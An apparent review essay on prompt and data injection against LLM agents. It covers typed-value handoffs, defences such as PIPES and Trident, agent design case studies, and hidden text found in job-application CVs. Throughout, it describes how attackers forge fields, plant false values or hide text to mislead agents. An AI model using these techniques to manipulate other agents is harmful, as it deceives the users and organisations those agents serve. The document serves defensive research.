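Their defence, PIPES, uses code to check fields that hold numbers, yes-or-no values or items from a fixed list. A language model then compares each free-text field with these checked values and with a description of what the field should contain. In the restaurant example, it would remove the tag, because a tag shouldn't state a rating and this one contradicts the rating field. For emails and web pages, which can be about almost anything, the model also considers why the agent requested them and who should have written them.

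With PIPES, attack success fell to 2.3% for Gemma and 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and utility rose by about two points for each. However, the test allowed only ten attempts, whereas Kurakin and colleagues allowed 320, and three of the six groups had only 20 attacks each. The check on free text also relies on another model's judgement, which a more persistent attacker might learn to get around.

PIPES treats a value's type as a sign that the value can be trusted, which is only sometimes right. For example, the delivery service calculates a restaurant's rating, but the restaurant may enter its own delivery time and can lie about it. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can get through if it fits its field, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict more trusted information.

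### Consequences for typed values and APIs

The privileged model in a typed handoff also reads displayed structure, because the values reach it as tokens in its context. But an attacker needs room to write something that looks like a field, and a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10 leaves no room for that. Choi and colleagues' results therefore don't undermine the case for typed values as a barrier to commands.

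A single string is enough to weaken a structured handoff. Both AgentSys and the two-agent system by Cheng and Tsao pass strings, which could imitate additional fields just as an email's body can. Neither team tested data injection, so their low attack success rates apply only to the commands they tried.

Typed values also don't help the quarantined model read the source correctly. Suppose the model receives all of a product's reviews in one JSON list and returns a score for each. A single review written to look like six could add six false scores and outweigh five honest ones in the median, even though each reviewer was supposed to count only once. Code can prevent this by splitting the list with a parser and passing each review to a separate model call, as in the map-reduce pattern. The false review could then add at most one false score.

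Nobody has published a test of data injection against a handoff limited to typed values. The 25.0% result for the dual-model design came from a version of CaMeL whose quarantined model could return strings, including a false address. A handoff that allowed only the number of an entry in the user's contact list would have ruled out addresses the attacker had invented, but the attacker could still have had the message sent to the wrong contact.

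The results mean that typed fields in an API give less protection than they seemed to. A shop's API may return a keyboard's price as a number from its own records, but if the same response includes the seller's title for the product, a model reading both could mistake part of the title for another price or product. The price is reliable when code reads it. An agent relies on enforced structure when it lets the shop's software filter the products by price, or writes a short program to count entries as Song and colleagues' agent did, but it relies on displayed structure when it pastes the whole response into its context and compares the prices itself.

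Another option is to mark the boundaries for the model in a form that text can't imitate. In *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), as in ASIDE, the application labels every token before the model reads it, to stop untrusted tokens from acting as instructions. To help against data injection, the labels would have to distinguish the sender from the body within a single tool output, and the model would have to learn which claims to trust from text with each label. Choi and colleagues likewise suggest extending training so that models learn to distinguish trusted from untrusted data, as well as instructions from data.

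### Responses since July 2026

Choi and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all the affected developers before submitting their work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. In July, Choi wrote in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's website, that the attack on web agents still worked on the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

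No developer seems to have published a fix by early December, and no other team seems to have repeated the experiments. *PIPES* is the closest follow-up, but it tests a different kind of false claim. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported in August that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released mitigations for the same coding agents (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex), but these were for separate flaws, such as a way around Gemini CLI's limits on running commands.

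*Agent Data Injection*, an article by the IT company FPT IS, found no reported use of data injection outside research and no entry for it in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. This is only weak evidence that criminals haven't used it, because searches for known command phrases would miss such attacks. It is not known how well the models released since July recognize boundaries.

### Letting code extract the trusted fields

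A modified version of Choi and colleagues' benchmark could show how much of the problem comes from letting models read structure. In most of the agents they tested, some model read the complete tool output, with trusted and untrusted fields together. In the modified version, code would extract every trusted field:

- If the user wants the maintainer's fix, code selects the comments whose author field names a maintainer and shows the model only those.
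- If the user wants to answer an email, code copies the address from the sender field into the email tool, and the model writes only the message.
- If the user wants a total, code adds up the transactions.
- Before a merge, code checks its own log to confirm that the agent has fetched the change.

The test would need a second condition in which code extracts the same fields correctly but pastes them into the context beside the untrusted text. If attacks failed when code passed the values straight to the tools and succeeded when it pasted them, the cause would be displaying the structure in the context, and developers could avoid much of the danger without strict tracking. If attacks succeeded in both conditions, they would have to work through what the text claims, as in the restaurant example, and better boundaries wouldn't stop them.

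Displayed structure deserves an equally hard test. Researchers could train a current model on many kinds of false records, then let attackers adapt to it over hundreds of attempts, using formats left out of its training. If the model still read nearly every boundary correctly, developers could rely on displayed structure for tasks where an occasional error does little harm. Both tests would also have to report utility, because code can extract a sender from an email service's records far more easily than from a scanned letter or a badly built web page.

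## What free text is still needed for, and what false data can do

Code can extract a sender's address or add up a list of payments because the email service and the bank keep those values in separate fields. Much of the information people ask agents to handle isn't stored that way. The case for typed values therefore depends on how many tasks an agent can complete when no free text reaches the model that chooses the actions, and on how much harm an attacker can still do by supplying false values.

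### What a task needs from the text

Some tasks need only a typed value from a text. An agent that collects invoices needs a yes or no for each file, and one that arranges a meeting needs a time from a list. A quarantined model can read the text and supply these values without passing on any of the original wording.

In other tasks, the text has to reach a person, but the model that acts doesn't have to read it. A user who asks for a summary of the lunch email will read the summary themselves. A shop's agent can forward a complaint to the right department knowing only the type of complaint. In both cases an opaque variable can carry the text.

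The hardest tasks are those where the meaning of the text must determine what the agent does next. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager forwards a caterer's email about a team event, and the user asks the agent to do whatever the caterer requests. The caterer might want a payment, some information or both, so nobody can plan the actions before the email is read. Bug reports are similar, which is why the bug-fixing agent with a typed handoff repaired about a third fewer bugs.

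Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which gives a first estimate of how common each need is. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks in which the agent can pass text along unread, 51 in which a quarantined model has to read the text but the text doesn't affect the agent's actions, and 20 in which it does. Opaque variables and a quarantined model should therefore be enough for 79% of the tasks.

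That share may be too high for real work. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses a stricter criterion and finds that only 6 of the 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan partway through, whereas people increasingly give agents open-ended tasks that require such revision. It adds that most instructions in outside text are harmless and helpful, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. An agent that doesn't see that request can't finish the purchase.

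### Tasks in which the text decides the next step

*Trident* introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan depends on untrusted content in 43 of the 45 tasks. In 22 of these, the user names the action, but a condition or choice depends on the content, such as whether a venue is confirmed. In 18, the content determines which actions to take and how many. In the other three, the user only tells the agent where to look, such as an email whose instructions it should follow.

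The researchers' own system, also called Trident, has a planner that never reads untrusted text. The planner sends typed questions to a quarantined model, such as whether the caterer's email contains an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it. Ordinary code counts each answer toward a total limit of *B* bits. An answer with *n* possible values counts as log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no counts as 1 bit and the choice of supplier as about 1.6. The code also counts signals such as a failed call. If everything outside the attacker's control is held fixed, the attacker can choose among at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> courses of action. The researchers proved this bound in the proof checker Lean.

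With GPT-4.1 and no attack, an undefended agent completed about 86% of the ReplanInject tasks and Trident completed 60.7%. CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading the content, completed 7.4%, and FIDES completed 4.4%. Typed answers therefore recovered most of the work these two designs lost. But Trident needs the user's approval for actions outside its policy. In the runs with attacks, it requested approval about once per task, and the researchers granted every request.

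They also tested FIDES with approvals, which completed 75.2% of the tasks under attack using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 64.4% for Trident. It did so by giving up the protection of typed values. Its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of the runs. The whole advantage came from the 18 tasks in which the content decides the actions. On the other 27, Trident completed 89.5% and FIDES 88.6%.

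The researchers read 48 of Trident's failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. In 18, the quarantined model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too early. Only one run failed because it needed text that Trident had withheld. This suggests that better models could recover much of the loss without reading free text. But a planner may choose the wrong record because it has only a few typed facts, and FIDES did better on those tasks with the same model when it could read the text.

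Harder tasks also weaken the guarantee. The shopping agent could receive only 121 different messages from a review, few enough to test. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for the quarantined model's answers alone. Even the low end of that range allows more than 500,000 combinations.

Users can avoid part of the problem by making more specific requests. *AutoDojo* found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action instead of naming one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI advises against broad requests such as telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed. Following this advice means reading more of the email first, which is some of the work the user wanted to delegate.

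### Four agents designed for safety

In each of their ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a particular agent and consider how far a developer can restrict it before it stops being useful. They assess the designs by argument rather than measurement.

The safest design for the product recommender uses a map-reduce agent to mark each review against fixed categories. Customers lose every point that falls outside the categories, though a model can suggest categories to include. A hostile reviewer can still get a product marked as fitting every category. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because the reviewer could do the same by writing an ordinary glowing review. They also considered having a model quote a review for each of its claims, but the customer would have to check the quotations, and these wouldn't show why the model had left out a rival product.

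The first design proposed for the résumé-screening assistant is a search that returns the CVs most similar to the job requirements, without a language model reading any of them. This search can rank CVs only by similarity. The map-reduce design is more flexible because a model also writes the criteria for scoring each CV. The recruiter may have to work hard to get a good template for written comparisons. Applicants can still raise their own scores, though not lower anyone else's.

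The booking assistant reads descriptions written by hotels and calendar entries written by other people. A hotel could plant text that makes an ordinary agent choose it, book an expensive suite or put the user's personal data in the comments field. The safest version sees when the user is free but not what the calendar entries say. It fixes its plan from the user's request, and a model without tools rates each hotel. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not assess what this version can no longer do or which attacks remain possible. Presumably it couldn't deal with a hotel that takes bookings only by telephone, and a hotel could still mislead the model that rates it. They do concede a weakness in an earlier version, which had only the user's access rights but still read text written by outsiders.

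The strictest design for the software engineering agent gives it only a formal list of an outside library's functions, so it loses all explanations and examples. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede only one weakness, an unlikely injection through that list. But even an accurate list can describe a malicious library, because it doesn't show what the code does when it runs. Asking the user to approve downloads wouldn't reliably help, because a hijacked agent could write code that depends on a malicious package and leave the user to install it.

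### The other six and a vendor's count

The table summarises the most restricted design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess for each of the other agents.

| Agent | Design | What it gives up | Weakness they concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| File assistant | An isolated model gives each file a yes or no, or a category | Tasks that need more than one simple decision per file | A hostile file can end up in the wrong place |
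| Database analyst | A model writes queries and analysis code without seeing the data, and the code runs in a sandbox | Checking whether the results answer the question | The analysis can still reveal data |
| Email and calendar assistant | A quarantined model drafts messages that the privileged model sends unread | Little, for most requests | The draft can contain private data or a new injection |
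| Furniture shop chatbot | The program matches each request to a list of approved ones | Requests the developer didn't foresee | Hostile wording can produce the wrong match |
| Medicine leaflet chatbot | The user sees only passages from the official leaflet | Flexible answers | A user can make it leave out warnings |
| Medical go-between for patients and doctors | A model reduces the patient's account to fixed fields | Symptoms that don't fit the fields | None |

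Ben Hirschberg (2026), a founder of the security company ARMO, counts a remaining weakness in eight of the ten case studies in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, all but the medical go-between and the software engineering agent. The count is correct for the most restricted design that the paper assesses in each case. But the paper also proposes later designs for the booking assistant and the shop chatbot without assessing them, and Hirschberg mentions this only for the booking assistant. Counting only the last design proposed for each agent, the paper acknowledges a weakness in six cases, leaves two unassessed, calls an injection unlikely in one and finds no scope for injection in one.

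Neither count is a good measure of the danger from strangers' text, because in the chatbot, leaflet and medical cases the hostile text comes through the user. The remaining weaknesses also differ greatly in importance, since a file in the wrong folder matters less than a stolen document. Hirschberg more usefully observes that the designs protect the choice of action much better than the values the action uses. ARMO sells software that monitors those values, but the case studies support the point.

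The medical go-between's fixed fields keep injections out of the summary, but a patient can still report a symptom they don't have.

### A false value in the correct format

A schema check only tests whether a value is in the allowed set, so a false value can pass. If a schema allows any whole number of years of experience from 0 to 50, an applicant who has worked for two years can claim 12. Lowering the maximum to 20 would exclude wilder claims but not this one. When a field allows two or more conflicting answers, at least one of them is false, so a schema can rule out every lie only by allowing a single answer.

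The amount of information in a value is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. A single yes or no can decide whether an agent pays an invoice. *Trident* acknowledges that one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits that action. Its bound limits how many courses of action an attacker can choose among but doesn't limit how harmful the worst one is.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested attacks that leave the user's task in place but change its outcome. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the marketplace's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99 as the correct refund. Both are valid amounts, and the agent is supposed to pay a refund.

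Across 90 such cases and five models, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with a policy on tool calls. A filter that removed suspected injections cut success to 2.4% for attacks that stated the attacker's goal outright, but only to 12.1% for false claims about the current situation. The models were not the latest, so the rates may have changed. The test was also easier for the models than many real situations, because the user's request always identified the record or procedure that would show the claim was false.

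### Hidden text in job applications

Job applications show what people do when they expect software to judge their claims. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see. The CVs came in two sets, with 83,277 from July 2024 to November 2025 and 113,405 from July 2019 to December 2025.

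Their detector first looks for text that is tiny, nearly the same colour as the background or otherwise invisible. A language model then checks whether each passage is an attempt to manipulate the screening. The detector flagged 993 CVs in the first set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the second (0.91%). More than 90% of these contained no instructions, only professional content such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

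The 1% figure could be too high or too low, though Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. They estimate that 86.1% of the detector's flags are correct, so roughly 280 of the 2,030 flagged CVs may have been flagged wrongly. They found nothing hidden in 100 CVs that two detectors had passed, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would mean several times as many missed cases as they found.

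The study's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the longer set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other set, the estimated number of affected CVs kept growing because people submitted more applications.

In 2019, before screening by language models was common, applicants were already hiding keywords, probably to fool ordinary keyword searches. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call this data injection. They use the term more broadly than Choi and colleagues do, since a hidden skill needn't be disguised as someone else's data, and the applicant may really have it.

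The study doesn't show whether hidden text got anyone an interview, because the CVs came without hiring decisions. In the controlled experiments in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), an injection improved an applicant's rank among similar candidates. The gain shrank as more candidates used injections and nearly vanished once about 80% of them did. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025), from work at the job site Indeed, presents real CVs written to make models overestimate the applicant's qualifications. The models in that paper extract facts from CVs, as a quarantined model does in a typed handoff.

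Separating the CV from the screener's instructions appears to work well against hidden commands. On a synthetic benchmark, *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) found that this separation alone stopped every attack, while a full set of filters without it let 16.7% through. But more than 90% of the hidden text in hireEZ's CVs contained no commands.

### Fraud or prompt injection

An applicant who lies in the visible text of a CV deceives human recruiters too, and few people would call that prompt injection. Researchers disagree about where ordinary fraud ends and prompt injection begins when a model reads the CV.

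Jacob and colleagues exclude false values from their definition of prompt injection, so their agents can have an attack success rate of zero and still be misled by a dishonest review. Choi and colleagues count false data as an injection only if the model treats it as data that the tool or the agent produced. Their definition would include a forged note from the recruiter but not a false skill in an applicant's own list.

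OpenAI defines prompt injection more broadly. *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as a form of social engineering, and one of its examples is an email whose misinformation leads an agent to share the user's bank statements. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* argues that recognising a well-developed attack becomes as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The Decoder calls the company's comparison with scams misleading. The comparison does fit poorly when a model simply obeys a planted command, since a scammer has to make a person believe something false, but it fits much better when an agent pays a false invoice.

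*Beyond Instruction Override* proposes that planted text is an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. A buyer has no right to set the refund, so the false refund policy is an injection. But if the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund, the buyer is the proper source, and a false answer is misinformation.

This is the most useful definition because it helps developers choose a remedy. If the source lacks authority, the agent should get the value from a source that has it. If the source has authority but may be lying, the agent needs independent evidence. The definition is hard to apply because people seldom state who has authority over what. Even on cases designed to make this explicit, two reviewers agreed only 84.7% of the time on whether a case met the authority condition.

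Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that any such rule can work perfectly. They judge each transfer of information by whether it suits its context, and argue that an attacker can always invent a context in which a forbidden transfer looks legitimate. A defender who responds with stricter rules will also block some legitimate transfers. The argument is strongest when the agent has only the attacker's account of the situation, and weaker when code can check a record that the attacker can't change.

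### Remedies for false data

Checking provenance, or where a value came from, suits decisions that have an authoritative source. Trident protects the payment to the caterer much as data-flow labels would. The account number must come from the company's own records, and the policy caps the amount at $5,000. But the email can still influence which of three known suppliers the agent pays.

Provenance doesn't help when the doubtful source is the only one with the information, as when an applicant describes a past job. An employer can look for a second source, such as the university that awarded a degree. Several sources help only if they are independent, and ten reviews written by one seller under different names count as one source.

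Comparing the visible page with the extracted text can expose hidden keywords. A similar check with the detector that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV. These checks detect only hidden text, so an applicant who states a false qualification in visible text will pass.

People can check data that software can't, but only if they have something to check it against. Trident shows the user the exact action and marks which values came from untrusted text. No ReplanInject attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and at most 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that many users would be closer to approving everything. Marking a value as untrusted also doesn't help a recruiter determine whether the applicant really has 12 years of experience. Employers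 usually hold an interview or a practical test before hiring anyone, which can provide evidence of the skill itself.

### A test on representative tasks

Benchmarks give different estimates of how much withholding free text reduces task completion, largely because their designers chose different tasks. The content of the text affects the agent's actions in about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks and nearly all of ReplanInject's. Under attack, Trident with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 89.5% of the 27 easier tasks and, by calculation from its overall score, about 27% of the 18 in which the content decides the actions. At those rates, it would complete about 83% of a user's requests if a tenth of them were the harder kind, and about 52% if six tenths were.

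Nobody has published the proportion of real requests that need free text. Researchers could find it by sampling requests from people who already use agents, with their consent, and sorting them by what they need from the text. They could then run each request through three versions of an agent built on the same model: one that reads everything, one that receives typed values and opaque variables, and one that may also ask the user. They would compare the share of tasks completed, the number of questions to the user and the cost. Using real applications also matters when testing attacks. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested 37 real applications and found them more vulnerable than those researchers normally use.

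To measure the harm from false data, the researchers could give the same false invoices, reviews and CVs to the agents and to people who do this work professionally. If the agent with typed values were deceived no more often than the people, and its mistakes did no more harm, existing fraud controls might be enough. If it were deceived more often, developers would need to add provenance or independent checks before letting it act alone, even if no attacker could give it a command.
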